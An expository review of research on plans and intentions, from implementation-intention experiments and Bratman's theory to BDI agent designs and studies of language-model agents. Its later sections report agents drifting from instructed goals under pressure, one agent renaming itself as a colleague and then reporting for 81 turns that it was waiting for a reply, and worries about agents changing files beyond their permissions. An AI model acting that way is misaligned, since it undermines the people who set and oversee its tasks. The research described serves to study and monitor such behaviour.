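David Nickerson and Todd Rogers tested a similar prompt by telephone on 287,228 people before the 2008 presidential primary in Pennsylvania. Some callers encouraged people to vote, some also asked whether they expected to, and some went on to ask when they would vote, where they would come from and what they would be doing beforehand. Public records showed that the questions about a plan raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among the people the callers reached. Neither encouragement alone nor asking people whether they expected to vote had a significant effect. This is good evidence that making a plan had an effect beyond that of being asked whether one expected to vote.

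Planning raised turnout by 9.1 points among people who were the only eligible voter at their address, but made no difference to the rest. One possible explanation is that people who live with other voters have already talked about when to go, so many of them had a plan before the callers asked.

Exercise has been harder to change. In 2018 Mariana Carrera and her colleagues reported a trial with 877 members of a private gym. Half of them chose days and times to come to the gym over the next two weeks, and the other half recorded the days on which they had exercised in the previous two. The planners came no more often than the others, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude all but small benefits. The planners did fill in their plans, and most of them thought that planning helps, so the result wasn't due to people ignoring the task.

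Several differences could explain why planning worked for flu shots and not for the gym. An employee who forgets the clinic may have no other chance, so remembering once is most of what she has to do. A gym is open every day, and someone who skips Tuesday can tell herself she will go on Wednesday. She also has to overcome the same reluctance each time, and forgetting may never have been her problem. Gym members also chose dates and times, but they didn't rehearse a link between a cue and an action as people do in the laboratory.

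Da Silva and colleagues' review gives some support to this last explanation. Wang and colleagues report that it found if-then plans had no significant effect on adults' physical activity when researchers did not reinforce them, but a small to medium effect when they did.

### Adding the obstacles

A plan can also fail because a person never fully committed to the goal or didn't think about what would get in the way. Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist who often works with Gollwitzer, developed an exercise called mental contrasting to address these problems. A person imagines having achieved her goal and then imagines the main obstacle. The contrast strengthens her commitment if she expects to succeed, and otherwise she tends to let the goal go.

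Researchers often combine this with an if-then plan, in which the obstacle becomes the cue. Someone who wants to run before work might realise that the obstacle is her warm bed, and decide that if she wants to switch off the alarm and stay there, she will put her feet on the floor. Participants usually choose their own wish, obstacle and plan, whereas researchers supply the wording in many experiments on if-then plans.

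Wang and colleagues pooled 24 tests of the combination outside the laboratory, with 15,907 participants. The average effect was 0.34, or 0.24 after a trim-and-fill correction for publication bias. The effect was larger when an experimenter led people through the exercise in person (0.47) than when they worked from a document or a web page (0.28).

The small studies in this average found much larger effects than the large ones. Two trials by René Kizilcec and Geoffrey Cohen tested an eight-minute version of the exercise on people taking online courses. They had 9,619 and 4,290 participants, together 87 per cent of everyone in the analysis. Their effects on completing a course were 0.09 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero. These trials have little influence on the overall average because the statistical model assumes that the true effect varies between studies, and so gives small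 studies nearly as much weight as large ones. If each participant counted equally, the average would be roughly 0.12.

The small studies may still be right. Most of them involved contact with an experimenter, whereas a person who clicks through eight minutes of instructions may not think very hard about her obstacles. Kizilcec and Cohen also found that the exercise helped people in individualist cultures, such as the United States, but not in collectivist ones. However, in 2020 Kizilcec and a larger group reported on about 250 online courses with a quarter of a million students. Planning exercises made students more active in the first few weeks but didn't raise the proportion who finished.

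It is also unclear how much the if-then plan adds to mental contrasting. For health, another meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues cite found an effect of 0.28 for mental contrasting alone within four weeks, and the same effect for the two combined. But two experiments that compared the methods directly, one on unhealthy snacks and one on negotiation, found the combination more effective than either part. Direct comparisons are better evidence because the people and goals are alike in each group, but there are very few.

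### Who benefits, and from which plans

Planning has some of its clearest benefits for people who have difficulty controlling their actions. Wieber and colleagues describe experiments in which if-then plans helped people with frontal lobe damage respond faster and led more people in opiate withdrawal to finish writing a CV within a day. Plans also helped stroke survivors and people with epilepsy take their medicine, and helped older people remember to check their blood pressure.

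Breitwieser and Reinelt found an average effect of 0.55 for children who had ADHD or were likely to have it. The effect was also larger for younger children, falling by about 0.05 with each year of age. In one experiment, children had to hold back a key press when they heard a tone. A plan helped those with ADHD but not the others, perhaps because the others could already do the task well. But all the studies of children with ADHD date from 2004 to 2011, and effects have generally been smaller since, so the larger effect for these children may partly reflect when they were studied.

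A plan can't do much for someone who doesn't care about the goal. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people were highly motivated, when they rehearsed the plan, and when it had an if-then form. The effect also varies with the kind of goal. In a review of diet that Wang and colleagues cite, it was 0.51 for eating more healthy food and 0.29 for eating less unhealthy food. Adding an apple to lunch takes one action at a definite moment, while avoiding crisps may mean resisting them whenever they are around.

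Badly chosen plans can fail even if people carry them out. Breitwieser and Reinelt imagine a child who plans to eat an apple whenever she watches her favourite programme, which is on once a week. She could follow this plan every week and still eat very little fruit. In two of the studies they reviewed, plans that children made for themselves worked only if the plans were good.

Plaete, De Bourdeaudhuij and colleagues (2016), in *The use and evaluation of self-regulation techniques can predict health goal attainment*, examined the plans of 452 adults who used a website to improve their diet or exercise. They counted "When it is Friday, I am going to sport" as vague, and gave the highest rating to plans that specified a time, a place and a duration. People with more specific plans had 3.5 times the odds of reaching their goal. If half of the people with vague plans succeeded, for example, about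 78 per cent of those with more specific plans would succeed.

People who made more plans were more likely to succeed with fruit and vegetables but less likely to succeed with exercise, where their odds of success were about a third as high. These are correlations, so they may reflect differences between people more than the effects of planning. Someone serious about swimming probably knows when the pool opens, and someone who makes many plans to exercise may be struggling to keep any of them.

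Specific plans can also have a drawback. Parks-Stamm and colleagues found that people with if-then plans were more likely to notice the opportunity they had planned for, but Wang and colleagues point out that they may find it harder to notice others. If Nora has decided to look for a taxi outside the hotel, she may fail to notice the airport bus. In *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, van Timmeren and de Wit (2023) ask more generally whether deliberately making a response automatic also makes people less flexible, as acquiring a habit does.

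It is unclear how long the benefits last. In 35 of the studies of children, researchers measured the outcome within a day. Effects were not significantly smaller when researchers waited longer, in some studies nearly four years, but in the studies with the longest delays they usually repeated the training in between.

### What the experiments say about the planning theory

The research on if-then plans supports Bratman's practical case for deciding in advance, at least for decisions about when and how to act. Everyone in the experiment meant to collect the coupon, and it was easy to collect, but those who had decided when and how to do it were more likely to follow through. This result also fits his view that someone who has decided to take a cab at six can order it without deciding again.

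Participants in both groups usually have the goal already, so these experiments compare more complete plans with less complete ones. They don't compare people who plan with people who act only on their present desires and beliefs. The null result at the gym therefore doesn't show that planning is useless, because people in the control group were free to make their own plans and many probably did. For the same reason, the successes don't show that an intention is more than a desire and a belief. The games with two restaurants are better evidence on that question. The experiments also don't test whether plans help people by ruling out conflicting options or by letting others rely on them.

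The mechanisms may seem too simple for Bratman's purposes, because a link between "avenda" and "press" that works before a person is aware of the cue looks more like a habit than a settled decision. But Gollwitzer holds that the link depends on the goal, and that the cue comes to mind easily only while the goal is active. If Nora learns at half past five that her flight is cancelled, we would expect her not to go ahead with the cab. Planners need to respond to such changes, and the worry about flexibility is that a well-rehearsed plan might make them less able to.

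None of this shows whether a plan has any rational authority. Researchers count a person as unsuccessful if she doesn't do what she planned, even if she had good reason to change her mind. A gym member who stays at home on Tuesday because her child is ill counts the same as one who forgot. If someone remembers her plan on the way to the cafeteria, but reconsiders and decides she doesn't want the coupon, researchers record that she didn't collect it, but not whether she made a mistake. Raz and Tenenbaum both accept that deciding early is often useful. They could advise Nora to make an if-then plan for the cab and still deny that having made it gives her any reason to go.

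## Software agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions

Someone who builds a robot can leave open whether a plan gives it a reason to act, but she needs it to finish deliberating before the world changes. In the 1980s, most planning programs searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, on the assumption that nothing else would change in the meantime. Decision theory offered a way to compare options, but it started from a finished list and did not account for the time the comparison took. In 1988, Bratman and colleagues used his theory to design a machine that could both find options and compare them under time pressure.

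A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs, goals and adopted plans separately and uses the adopted plans to limit further deliberation. "Belief" here just means a stored statement about the world, and "desire" and "intention" are likewise technical terms for the stored goals and adopted plans.

### The 1988 architecture

The agent stores its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted separately. It also has a plan library of recipes, which describe what an action would achieve and under what conditions. A robot can store a recipe for replacing a fuse without intending to replace one.

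Four processes use these stores. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to fill in partial plans. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when the agent detects a change in its surroundings. All these options go to a filtering process, where a compatibility filter removes those that conflict with the adopted plans, but an override lets some of them through if they meet conditions the designer has set. A deliberation process then weighs the remaining options and adds the chosen one to the agent's plans.

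The filter is useful only if it takes much less computing than deliberation. It might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. A filter this simple will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" when it lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans and "clogged" when it blocks options that don't.

They illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Picture tubes often burn out, so Rosie's means-end reasoner produces a plan to replace the tube, and the robot brings a new one. When Rosie arrives, it detects that someone has turned the contrast off.

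1. The opportunity analyser proposes turning up the contrast.
2. This option fails the compatibility filter, because Rosie intends to fix the display by replacing the tube.
3. The option triggers the override, so Rosie considers it anyway.
4. The deliberation process compares the two repairs. Turning up the contrast is much cheaper, so Rosie drops its intention to replace the tube and adopts the new option.

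Rosie intends to fix the terminal throughout and changes only the means. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. They vary the story to show that either can be a mistake:

| What Rosie finds | Override | What happens | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Triggered | Rosie switches to a much cheaper repair | Yes |
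| The old tube is repairable | Triggered | Rosie repairs it, but the small gain isn't worth the time spent deliberating | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Triggered | Rosie deliberates, then replaces it as planned | No |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Not triggered | Rosie uses its own tube | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Not triggered | Rosie misses an improvement that was worth the deliberation | No |
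| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would displace important work | Not triggered | Rosie uses its own tube and gets on with its work | Yes |

No setting of the override avoids every mistake. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though it will sometimes waste time reconsidering when the tube is nearly worn out. If spare tubes differ very little, it should probably not reconsider which one to use. The Tileworld experiments later measured this trade-off.

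### The control loop

Bratman and colleagues described a design, not a working program. According to *Planning Agents*, the first BDI architecture that anyone implemented was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. Many later systems follow a loop that Rao and Georgeff (1995) set out. In simplified form:

```
set up beliefs, goals and intentions
repeat
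    options = recipes that fit the latest events    # planning
    chosen = select from options                    # deliberation
    add chosen to intentions
    carry out the next step of an intention
    take in new events
    drop intentions believed achieved               # reconsideration
    drop intentions believed impossible             # reconsideration
```

Courses on the subject usually separate the first two activities. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) define deliberation as deciding what to achieve, which produces intentions, and means-ends reasoning as deciding how to achieve it, which produces plans. The two are less distinct in the loop above, because the agent finds ready-made recipes and then chooses between them.

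The agent takes in new events after each step, so it can respond to them in the middle of a plan. But the last two lines allow only very limited reconsideration. When Rosie detects that the contrast is off, it has not yet replaced the tube and still could, so neither line removes the intention to replace it. To make Rosie reconsider, a designer has to add something like the override, which sends an existing intention back for deliberation.

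### Intention as a persistent goal

Other researchers tried to state in logic what such an agent's commitment consists in. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defined intention in terms of a persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give the definition in a slightly different form:

P-GOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p))

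Here ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, □¬p means that p is false from now on, and UNTIL(A, B) means that B stays true until A is true. Let x be Nora, p be that she is home, and q be that she has to work on Monday. Nora has a persistent goal of being home if she believes that she isn't home yet, has the goal of being home at some point, and will keep that goal until she believes that she is home, that she never will be, or that she doesn't have to work on Monday.

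An intention to do something is a persistent goal of having done it while believing, throughout the action, that one was doing it. If Nora intends to order a cab and her phone accidentally orders one from inside her pocket, she may no longer need to order one, but she hasn't carried out her intention.

Cohen and Levesque thus build intentions out of beliefs and goals, which Bratman thinks can't be done. They avoid the usual objection, that a desire can change at any moment, by including persistence in the definition. But this makes it impossible to describe someone who abandons an intention for no good reason. If Nora gives up her goal on Sunday because her friends beg her to stay, the third condition was false on Thursday, so by their definition she never had the intention.

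Levesque and colleagues met a version of this problem when they extended the theory to two agents. Suppose one driver is leading another home, and they share a goal that lasts until both believe it is achieved or impossible. If the leader privately realises that he doesn't know the way, he has to drop the goal before the other driver finds this out, which implies that they never shared it. Levesque and colleagues therefore require only that each driver either have the original goal or, having found that it is achieved or impossible, have the goal of making this known to both. So the leader can't just speed off, and the follower has to signal when he recognises his own street.

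In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) try to repair three further faults that Munindar Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theory in 1992. First, the theory assumes that nobody keeps a goal forever. It therefore implies that Nora will win a lottery, even if she never buys a ticket, as long as she has a persistent goal of winning, never comes to think it impossible, and is never wrong about whether she has won. Second, under the theory, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it can't have the goal of having just done what it believes it has just done. Third, an agent has to know every step in advance, so it can't pursue two projects at once without knowing how their steps will alternate.

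The third fault is the most serious for a theory based on Bratman's, since he holds that plans are normally partial. Creel and colleagues add a weaker kind of intention that doesn't require a known plan. They fix the second fault by tying each action to an outcome. A lumberjack can intend one chop after another because each is meant to make a deeper cut. To deal with the lottery, they assume that agents don't put off acting forever.

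### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic state alongside belief and goals. They represent each way the world might be, for all the agent knows, as a tree of possible futures whose branches are the choices open to the agent. The agent believes whatever is true in all these trees. Its goals correspond to trees with some branches pruned, and its intentions to trees it has pruned further.

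A designer can then choose a separate rule for how long an intention persists, and Rao and Georgeff describe three. Under blind commitment, Nora keeps her intention to fly home until she believes that she has done so. Under single-minded commitment, she also drops it if she stops believing that she can, for example because the airline has cancelled every flight. Under open-minded commitment, she keeps it only as long as flying home is still one of her goals. She would therefore drop it if her friends persuaded her that getting home doesn't matter, while under the other two rules she would keep it.

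Rao and Georgeff also require agents to believe that what they intend is possible. A blindly committed Nora can't give up her intention when the airline cancels the flights, so she has to go on believing that she can catch one.

An agent can also combine these rules. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its chosen means. It could give up fixing the terminal, but while it still meant to fix it, it would carry on replacing the tube even after finding that the contrast was off. None of the three rules covers the time and effort that deliberation takes, which was the point of the override. Rao and Georgeff leave that kind of reconsideration to later work.

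Rao and Georgeff's system also has a fault like the one in the lottery example. They assume that an agent eventually gives up every intention. A blindly committed agent gives one up only when it believes it has succeeded, so the assumption implies that every such agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, whether or not it does anything. They acknowledge this and prove a more useful result for single-minded agents that do only what they intend and, at each step, keep their beliefs about what their actions will lead to.

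### Expected side effects

Both theories have to deal with results that an agent expects but doesn't intend. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt. She doesn't intend the pain, but it is easy to write a logic in which she does.

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent chooses among courses of events that she believes possible. If she chooses to get a filling and believes that every filling hurts, every course of events she chooses includes pain, so pain becomes one of her goals. Cohen and Levesque reply that it needn't be a *persistent* goal, because she could drop it if she came to believe that the filling would be painless, even though she had neither suffered the pain nor come to think it impossible. Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help someone who never stops believing that fillings hurt.

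In their own logic, every tree the agent believes possible must contain a goal tree, but she may also have goal trees that match nothing she believes possible. In one of these, the filling doesn't hurt. Pain therefore doesn't occur in all her goal trees, so it isn't one of her goals, however firmly she expects it.

This solves the formal problem but doesn't explain why the patient doesn't intend the pain. Bratman's account of what intentions do explains it better. An agent who intends something has to work out how to achieve it, rule out conflicting options, and keep track of whether she has succeeded. The patient doesn't look for ways to be in pain, and she wouldn't ask the dentist to try again if it didn't hurt. She can also take a painkiller, which someone who intended the pain would have to rule out.

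Rao and Georgeff's solution covers only what an agent believes will follow from her action. Their agents still intend everything that follows logically from their intentions, and even every logical truth, including that it will either rain or not rain on Sunday.

### What the designs left out

In a typical BDI system, a programmer writes the recipes and the agent selects from them. This works well in a repair shop with known faults, but Rosie can't fix a fault that nobody foresaw. The basic loop doesn't include learning, so if Rosie wasted an hour deliberating about each of fifty old tubes, it would do the same with the next one. Bratman and colleagues suggested that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier after too many missed opportunities. They left open how an agent should detect that a plan was about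 to become incoherent, or monitor its plans as its beliefs changed.

The designs don't explain why an agent should be consistent. The filter enforces consistency in the 1988 architecture, while Rao and Georgeff assume it in their logic. Under that logic, if Nora intends both to catch the flight and to be at Anna's dinner, she believes she can do both. The logic therefore can't describe her on Friday, when she intended both and knew that she couldn't do both, so it can't explain what was wrong with her plans.

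Designers may not need such an explanation, because they can judge a robot's habits by their results. Bratman similarly suggested in 1992 that the unrestricted two-level theory of stability, which he rejected for reflective people, might suit the design of a planner with limited resources. On that theory, a robot could be right to follow a good habit even when dropping its plan would obviously be better.

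### Reward-maximising agents and language models

Many modern agents have no separate store of intentions. A program trained by reinforcement learning, for example, learns which actions tend to lead to the most reward. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes measures of agency and of an "intention quotient" for agents that make decisions in an uncertain environment, which he models as a Markov decision process like the one in the restaurant experiments. The measures are meant to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm, partly by examining what it would have done in similar situations. Investigators could use them on an agent that stores no plans, but they would be judging whether its behaviour looked intentional rather than whether it had settled anything in advance.

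Language models have revived interest in the older designs because they can propose plans for tasks that no programmer foresaw, though those plans may not work. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested four language models on 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. The models received each task in ordinary English. A formal model of the task in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, determined whether each action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal. Because PDDL is not a BDI logic, this method tests an agent's plans and actions but does not show what the agent believes or intends.

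In one condition, the model had to write a complete plan. In the other, it acted step by step and could check the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. The best system solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks by writing a plan but only 16 by acting, even though an agent in the second condition could have read the description, written a full plan and then carried it out. The agents checked the state before just 7 per cent of their actions, and most of their failures came from attempting something impossible. Adding a second copy of the model to criticise each proposed action didn't help, since it had only the same information as the first.

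The other ten tasks had no solution. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck in the city where a package had to go. The systems recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, and they wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues contrast this with Cohen and Levesque's rational agent, which drops a goal once it believes the goal is impossible. But the systems may not have noticed that the tasks were impossible, in which case they didn't break this rule.

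Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also compare the systems to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering. The resemblance is only partial, because a bold agent has a plan to finish, while the researchers think these systems often committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

The results are weak evidence about the best current systems, because the models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all far older than today's leading models. The researchers chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models. Success depended more on the model than on the prompting method, which also suggests that newer models could do much better.

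Some researchers now use language models to select plans inside BDI agents. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a different combination, in which a separate program checks each action before it takes effect. This resembles the 1988 filter, since a simple check limits what a more powerful but less reliable process can do. However, the program would compare an action with the rules of the task, while the filter compares an option with the agent's other plans. The program could stop Rosie from fitting a tube that Rosie hadn't brought, but it would need a record of what Rosie had already decided to do to detect that the repair would make Rosie late for its next job.

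## Do language-model agents keep to their plans?

Rosie's design includes a separate store for adopted plans, but a language-model agent may not have one. In such an agent, a program runs a language model in a loop, and the model takes actions, receives the results and continues towards a goal. If the agent keeps to a plan, it does so because of the model's training, the text in its context window or the program that runs it.

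### Long tasks and limited context

Arike, Donoway and colleagues noted in *Technical Report* (2025) that agents had recently begun to solve engineering and research problems that take human experts an hour. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the length of task that agents complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a person, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have passed six hours by the end of 2026. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey from August 2026, describes much longer runs, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered.

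A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context, and every call to the model takes time and costs money. An agent on a long task therefore can't reread everything and weigh every option before each action. Its early steps also have to fit its later ones, since code it writes in the first hour must work with code it writes in the fifth. On Bratman's account, these pressures lead people to plan. But Nora normally remembers that she has booked a flight, whereas a model's decision doesn't change its trained parameters and lasts only if something keeps a record of it.

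The simplest record is the context. It usually begins with a system prompt in which the developer states the goal, and it also contains the model's earlier messages. When the context gets too long, the program may replace part of it with a summary, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can silently erase things the agent needed.

Goldstein and Levinstein observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that coding agents often write a list of steps and then work through it. A list saved in a file can remain available after the model's context is shortened, but it helps only if the model reads it again. In other designs, the program surrounding the model has its own store. The chat program in Yang's *Proactive AI* (2026), for example, keeps a queue of messages that it may send later. If a user mentions an interview tomorrow, the program can queue a message wishing her luck, then remove it if she writes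 that the interview has been cancelled.

### Drifting from a goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. To measure it, Arike and colleagues had four models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. In the system prompt, they told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Buying any given share advanced only one of these goals. They then used emails and news stories to press the model towards the other goal, without directly telling it to switch.

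The drift score measures how much less of the available money an agent puts into the right shares under this pressure than without it. If an agent invests 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell to nearly zero when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions.

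In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits first, as a means to cutting emissions later, and switch when the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was sometimes keeping a few old shares it should have sold. The other models also erred more by keeping the wrong shares than by buying them.

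To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the model's own messages with random sentences, drift grew with the number of such messages. They infer that models tend to continue patterns of conduct already in their context. Most of the correlations behind this inference were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

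In the harder version, the agents were also too persistent, although the word "drift" suggests a lack of commitment. They continued with a sub-plan after the larger plan required them to stop, which Makowski calls inertia. This is nearly the reverse of what Bratman's law student did when she kept her larger plan and changed the details.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them continue from a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment. In one version, several models invested new money correctly but again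 failed to sell the old shares.

Most models recovered better in a simulated emergency department than in the trading experiments. The system prompt told them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but messages urged them to prioritize by medical need. So the effect of a bad history depends on the task. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times and each hospital experiment only five times. Every experiment used two clearly opposed goals, and stronger models have appeared since.

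Real assignments are rarely so clear. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that evaluators have no agreed way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation. An agent that departs from its original plan by changing its priorities may be responding properly to new intelligence, or it may have misread its orders.

### How far ahead to commit

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that commit to long plans with agents that commit to short ones. In one of its two tasks, an agent has to reach a coin in a building with nine rooms. It knows which room the coin is in but not how the rooms connect. A "conservative" agent plans only as far as the connections it has seen. An "aggressive" agent guesses the rest, plans all the way to the coin, and makes a new plan when a move fails.

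Across three language models, long and short plans succeeded about equally often. Without hints about the layout, long plans saved few model calls and failed much more often along the way, because most of the guesses were wrong. The researchers then supplied statistics, for example that one room lies west of another 83 per cent of the time. With these, long plans needed about 40 per cent fewer calls than short ones, though they still ran into more failures before reaching the coin.

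Commitment alone doesn't explain this saving, because the conservative agents never received the statistics. The statistics were also accurate, and some of the aggressive agents treated them almost as facts, so misleading ones could have badly hurt their performance. A mixed strategy, which starts with long plans and turns cautious after several failures, kept most of the saving with fewer failures when the model wrote its plans directly. Huang and colleagues recommend long plans where mistakes do little harm and the agent has reliable information. Long plans are therefore better suited to a familiar website, where a wrong click is easy to undo, than to a laboratory, where a wrong step may not be.

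In Tileworld, the value of commitment depended on how fast the world changed. In Huang's rooms, which never change, the value depends on how well the agent can guess what it hasn't seen.

An agent can also look far ahead without committing itself. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model questions that required following links through a network of facts. Suppose one link scores 3 now and leads to nothing, while another scores 1 now and leads to a link worth 10. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring next link chooses the first and ends with 3 points instead of 11. In the experiments, agents of this kind often made this mistake at the first step and rarely recovered. When forced to take the right first step, they did as well as agents that looked ahead.

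Wang, Wu and colleagues built an agent that simulates several steps ahead, judges the first step by where it leads, takes only that step, and then repeats the process. With this method, a small model often did better than GPT-4o did when reasoning step by step.

This is limited evidence that agents need foresight and no lasting intentions. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave the look-ahead agent complete information about its surroundings, and nobody else was relying on what it would do next, so the test left out much of what makes planning worthwhile for Bratman. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a related objection to him from reinforcement learning. It disputes his claims that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and turns an agent from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. In line with this objection, the look-ahead agent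 keeps choosing where to go while it works out how to get there.

### Taking the plan away

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes goals, hypotheses and actions, and ordinary code decides what to accept. The code also keeps a plan and shows it to the part of the model that acts. To test the effect of the stored plan, Arjmandi ran the system on interactive puzzle games with the plan store switched on and off.

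When the store was off, the code measured abandonment by computing the plan that the full system would have adopted, without showing it to the agent, and checking whether the agent's actions matched it. The abandonment score was 0 with the store on and 1, the maximum, with it off.

The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because without the store the agent never saw the plan it was scored as abandoning. The result shows that the model didn't arrive at the same steps independently, which is different from making a plan and then dropping it. It also comes from one game with three runs in each condition, and the score was undefined in one of the three runs without the store. No version of the system completed a level in 52 runs, so we can't tell whether following the stored plan helped. The experiment does show that an external program can keep a model to a plan.

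### When the user changes her mind

Suppose Nora asks an agent to find her a hotel. It searches the city, keeps the hotels in the centre and then removes those with poor ratings. If she then asks to see reviews as well, all this work is still usable. But if she says she would rather be near the airport, its selection of central hotels is out of date, and so is the list of well-rated hotels it drew from that selection.

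In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026), an agent must decide whether to keep, patch or discard each earlier result. If the user, Nora, changes her request but not her rating preference, a model that checks only the rating filter may wrongly keep that filter's result. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule that considers each step in isolation can always avoid stale results while using as few resources as possible.

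Instead, the model can classify the user's change once, and ordinary code can trace which results it affects. On a set of travel tasks, the best possible policy cost 43 per cent less than starting again. GPT-4o achieved 44 per cent of that saving when it judged each result separately, and 90 per cent when it classified the change once, even though the user's request was worded indirectly. The method needs an accurate record of which results depend on which requirements. Chowdhury also wrote or generated the changes of mind instead of collecting them from real users.

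In a test with GPT-5, the agent passed 11 per cent of the tasks when it kept its earlier results and the full message history, no more than when it started over. When it kept the results but saw only a summary of what was done and what remained, it passed 52 per cent. The long history may have drawn the agent back to the old goal, as Arike and colleagues' explanation of drift would suggest, but a summary may also just be easier to use.

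### Which of Bratman's roles do agents fill?

In Bratman's theory, an intention settles a question about what to do, raises further questions about how to do it, rules out incompatible options, resists reconsideration and controls action. A user or developer usually sets a language-model agent's goal, and the agent chooses many of the means. If a coding agent has decided to keep the existing database, it can plan its next steps around that decision. But the question stays settled only while the decision is in the agent's context or the agent consults another record of it.

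Models need the least help with identifying and solving problems about how to reach a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide an objective into smaller tasks, write the code, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Bratman's traveller fills in a partial plan in much the same way.

Filtering depends more on the surrounding program. Arike and colleagues worry that a coding agent with permission to change only certain files might gradually start changing others. A simple permission check would block those changes, whatever the model's reasoning. Chowdhury's code is closer to Bratman's filter because it checks earlier results against the whole plan.

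Agents often resist reconsidering their plans, though not always sensibly. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that had to use a company's chat system to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. They used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent, evidence of the agent's mistake had appeared before the end, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Because they studied only failures, we can't tell how often agents ignore such evidence and succeed anyway.

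Yang's chat program must reconsider whether a stored message still makes sense before sending it, even when the planned time has arrived, whereas Bratman's traveller normally orders his cab at six without deciding again. Constant reconsideration is practical for an occasional message but not for an agent with thousands of steps.

A plan also has to control what the agent does. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents don't always carry out their plans, and that a check at the end may catch the deviation only after much wasted work. It proposes a second model that watches for drift during the run and corrects it. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, some agents identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Bratman treats a plan's control over action as part of what it is for a person to have an intention, but a language-model agent may need another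 program to supply that control.

The best candidate for having intentions is therefore the whole agent, including its records and the program that runs it. Similarly, if Nora always consulted her calendar and acted on what she found, the calendar would help to explain how her decisions guide her later conduct, even though it has no intentions itself.

### Does any of this amount to intending?

Goldstein and Levinstein consider interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if those states best explain its behaviour. On this view, it seems natural to call a coding agent's current plan an intention. They raise three doubts: users set the agent's goals, each session may begin without any memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of dispositions that its training and various instructions have produced. They conclude that the evidence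 is inconclusive.

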